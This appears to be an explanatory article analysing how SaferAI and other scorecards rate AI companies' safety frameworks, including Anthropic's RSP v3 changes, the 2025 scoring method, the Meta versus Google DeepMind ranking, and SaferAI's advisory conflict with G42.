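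Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. But a commenter there recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly telling him that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also asked how far Anthropic had broken promises it had already benefited from.

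Williams and Freund assess the change more favourably in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. They had thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause, and they preferred that it admit this openly rather than make a commitment it would not keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards. But Williams and Freund expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without disclosing more. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

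SaferAI has not published a grade for version 3. Its latest scores for Anthropic are for version 2.2, which it assessed in 2025. Grading version 3 would test SaferAI's criteria in a new way, because Anthropic now openly weighs risk against benefits and competitors' behaviour. SaferAI hoped to constrain this kind of comparison with a limit set in advance.

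## The 2025 ratings: a new method, and Meta ahead of Google DeepMind

SaferAI published a second edition of its ratings on 17 July 2025, this time as percentages. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. TIME reported that no company did better than "weak". Meta moved ahead of Google DeepMind, whose score had been twice Meta's in October 2024.

Google DeepMind told TIME that its approach to safety went well beyond what the ratings captured. Campos did not dispute that Google did some good safety research, but said it scored low because it made few solid commitments in its policies. He also called its release of the model Gemini 2.5 without safety information an "egregious failure". That release could not have affected the score, because SaferAI's graders now read only the companies' safety frameworks.

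Stelling and colleagues later applied the same method to all twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. In the April 2026 version of their paper, scores range from 8% for Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54%.

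That hypothetical company would do best on governance, scoring 75% against a median of 20%, but would score only 39% on risk analysis, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy good governance from banking, aviation and nuclear power but have not done so, whereas good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta) scored highest. Smaller companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because nobody presses them to deliver.

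### What SaferAI changed

The second edition had 65 weighted criteria in four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance, which was new. Graders scored each criterion 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI wanted to distinguish a company that never mentioned a practice from one that barely did. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

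SaferAI wanted criteria detailed enough for a company to see exactly what it had missed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* uses broader criteria such as robustness, which name a desirable quality but don't specify which practices would achieve it. Stelling and colleagues also intend to keep the method fixed, so that later scores will show whether a company has improved.

SaferAI left governance out of its 2024 ratings to avoid giving companies credit twice for the same thing. It added governance in 2025, arguing that clear roles and independent oversight stop competitive pressure from gradually weakening a company's safety practices. The new criteria include whether a company has an executive risk officer who is not also responsible for the risky decisions.

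The other large change was that graders read only the companies' frameworks, not their other public documents. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continuing work, while a paper may describe something a company did once. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a grader can't tell whether it continues. Second, some companies publish far more than others, which could favour the largest. Third, model cards vary so much in depth, even within one company, that graders struggle to treat them consistently.

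The first reason is the strongest. The second is less convincing because a company that publishes more safety research may simply be doing more of it. SaferAI's new method compares companies' promises more fairly but leaves out evidence about what they actually do.

### Why the two editions cannot be compared directly

Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because SaferAI changed its method between them. Converted to percentages, Anthropic's original 2.2 out of 5 is 44% and its revised 1.9 is 38%, so its 35% in 2025 looks like a fall of nine points or three, but that difference combines any change in Anthropic with the change in method. TIME reported that the scores of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen, and added that, according to the researchers, the more detailed method accounted for some of the differences. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely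 lacking* (2025) incorrectly said that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" in October 2024.

The governance dimension alone was enough to change the order. The table gives the scores from the later paper's main results, along with an average that excludes governance.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
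| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 32.7% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 19.7% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23.3% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 16.0% |

OpenAI would rank first if the governance dimension were excluded. The new dimension therefore helped Anthropic, while the narrower reading list may have hurt it, and nobody can tell from the published scores which effect was larger. Part of Anthropic's decline reflected a real change in its policy, since in May 2025 it had removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covered, but it is unclear how many points it lost for this.

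Google DeepMind's decline is even harder to interpret, because the new method could account for the entire fall. TIME put Meta's old score at 14%, and Google DeepMind's was twice that, so Google DeepMind fell from about 28% to 20%. The company publishes a lot of research, which could no longer earn it credit, and governance was its weakest dimension.

The gains of Meta and xAI are more believable because both companies published their first frameworks between the two editions, which would have raised their scores under almost any method. The size of the gains is uncertain. SaferAI would have to regrade the 2024 documents with the 2025 criteria to measure it properly.

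### How Meta passed Google DeepMind

In the later paper, Meta's lead over Google DeepMind is down to one point, 21% to 20%. The lead comes from governance, where Meta scores 15% and Google DeepMind 12%, both below the median. Their other three scores have the same average, 23.3%, with Meta at 23%, 27% and 20% and Google DeepMind at 22%, 21% and 27%. Averaging all four rounded scores gives Meta 21.25% and Google DeepMind 20.5%, a gap of 0.75 points.

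Meta did better on governance mainly because it explained more clearly how it decides whether to go ahead with a model and mentioned a specific leadership team that takes part. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that might review the company's decisions, but version 3, published in September 2025, refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered one of the company's governance scores because of this change.

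The paper's appendix gives different scores for risk analysis: 30% for Meta and 18% for Google DeepMind, instead of 27% and 21%. Its totals are 22% and 20%. Meta leads in both tables, but on the appendix's figures it would lead even without governance, by 24.3% to 22.3%.

SaferAI attributes Meta's lead over Google DeepMind to the wording and detail of their frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta commits more explicitly to risk modelling. Its framework lists the catastrophes Meta wants to prevent and describes a scenario for each, such as an AI system that breaks into a fully patched company network without human help. Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies, and Google DeepMind scored 13%. Meta also says more about looking for new risks after a model's release.

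Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion in version 3 of its framework. Version 2 said that the company's safety case "will be updated" through red teaming and revised threat models, while version 3 says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also removed some numbers. For example, it had defined one threshold as substantially accelerating AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate, but now compares the acceleration only with "historical rates". Its total in the paper is still 20%, the same as in July, so it must have made up most of these losses elsewhere.

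Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four kinds of risk SaferAI looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also linked its capability thresholds to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and gave reasons for each link. SaferAI explains how Meta caught up, but the two companies' strengths nearly cancel out, so Meta's small lead is little evidence of which framework is better.

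### Other scorecards put Google DeepMind ahead

AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies on a wide range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), published the same day as SaferAI's ratings, gave Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since the other two assessments also count things like model cards and safety research, and they say the assessments complement one another. Scope explains only part of the difference, because two groups of graders ranked the companies differently even when they looked at much the same kind of document. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) also grades safety frameworks separately, and it gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+ for theirs.

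The more likely explanation is that the institute's expert panel judged how good the policies were, while SaferAI's criteria mostly record whether a company has made a commitment. The full report on the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes but criticizes its trigger for safeguards as too high. Meta acts when a model would "uniquely enable" one of its scenarios. A model that made an attack much easier, but no easier than a competitor's model already did, might never meet that test. The threshold also becomes harder to reach if competitors lower their standards.

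SaferAI's graders commented on this wording but still gave Meta 50% for its capability thresholds, the joint highest mark. Google DeepMind received 25%, partly because it had mostly defined a single level for each risk where Meta had several. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company could also earn marks for promising outside audits and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. They answer that judging the quality of a process would require internal documents and evidence that the safeguards work. That is true for audits, but graders can see from the published text when a threshold is too high, and could mark it down without confidential information.

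Meta has since improved in the Future of Life Institute's index as well, rising from sixth to fourth place in July 2026. Google DeepMind was still in the top three.

### Judgement and weights

Percentages look more precise than this kind of grading can be. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, admitted in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he did not "feel great about the numbers" on his own site, but thought they were much better than nothing. One reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant.

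In SaferAI's ratings, a mark of 50% on a single criterion means that a company has a structured approach with important gaps. Two researchers divided the first round of scoring, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons, with quotations, for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can see exactly where they disagree with a mark, which an overall impression would not allow.

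The totals are still sensitive to small differences in grading. Meta received 75% for describing its risk tolerance in words, and the next mark down is 50%. That criterion is worth about 2.3% of the overall score, so the lower mark would have reduced Meta's total by almost 0.6 points, most of its lead over Google DeepMind in the main results. The paper also contains inconsistencies of this size. The main text gives Meta 50% for its process for finding new risks after release, while the appendix gives it 75%.

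The weights matter just as much. Stelling and colleagues set them by their own judgement of each criterion's importance. Within risk identification, they give 40% to covering known risks, where Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta, and 40% to risk modelling, where Meta is well ahead. If they had given 50% to known risks and 30% to risk modelling, Google DeepMind would have finished with about 21.2% and Meta with 20.7%. Neither split is obviously wrong. Changes like these would not remove the large gaps, such as the one between OpenAI and Meta.

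Another criticism is that the standard is unrealistic. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and agree that low scores are natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They chose it because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to offer the same assurance as those industries. That justifies the standard, but a score of 34% against it is not a failing grade in the usual sense.

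The 54% that a company with all the best provisions would score is a useful second yardstick, because every one of those provisions already exists somewhere. But SaferAI built it from the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, so any overgenerous mark is likely to raise it. It is also unclear whether one company could keep all these promises at once.

### SaferAI's work for G42

G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third in the later paper with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in footnotes. They also published their reasons for G42's marks, so anyone can check them.

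G42 scored 90% for having a management committee dedicated to AI risk, and no other company scored above 25%. The score fits G42's framework, which names the committee and its members. The framework also promises outside audits every year.

The ranking could mislead even if the graders were not lenient. A company advised by its future examiner can learn what the examiner looks for, so a high score may reflect good advice on the criteria more than good risk management. Without governance, the dimension SaferAI had just added, G42 would have come fifth instead of third, behind both Meta and Google DeepMind. Because SaferAI both advised and rated G42, a footnote is not enough. SaferAI could have asked outsiders to score G42, or published G42's marks without ranking it.

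### Frameworks as legal documents

Since SaferAI's first ratings, the EU's Code of Practice and California's transparency law, SB 53, have given frameworks a legal role. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the code sets criteria their frameworks must meet. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally.

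This strengthens the case for reading frameworks closely, and for SaferAI's decision to mark down vague wording. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using a framework to develop a company's own methods and using it to let a regulator hold the company to its word. Phrases like "may" and "as appropriate" are reasonable for the first purpose, because the company doesn't yet know what will work, but they are hard for a regulator to enforce. Stelling and colleagues find that current frameworks suit the first purpose better than the second, while the new laws are written as if frameworks served the second.

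SaferAI's percentages don't measure legal compliance, though Stelling and colleagues say their criteria resemble parts of the EU code and suggest matching the two in future work. The scores also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It found the new versions still had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who makes decisions.
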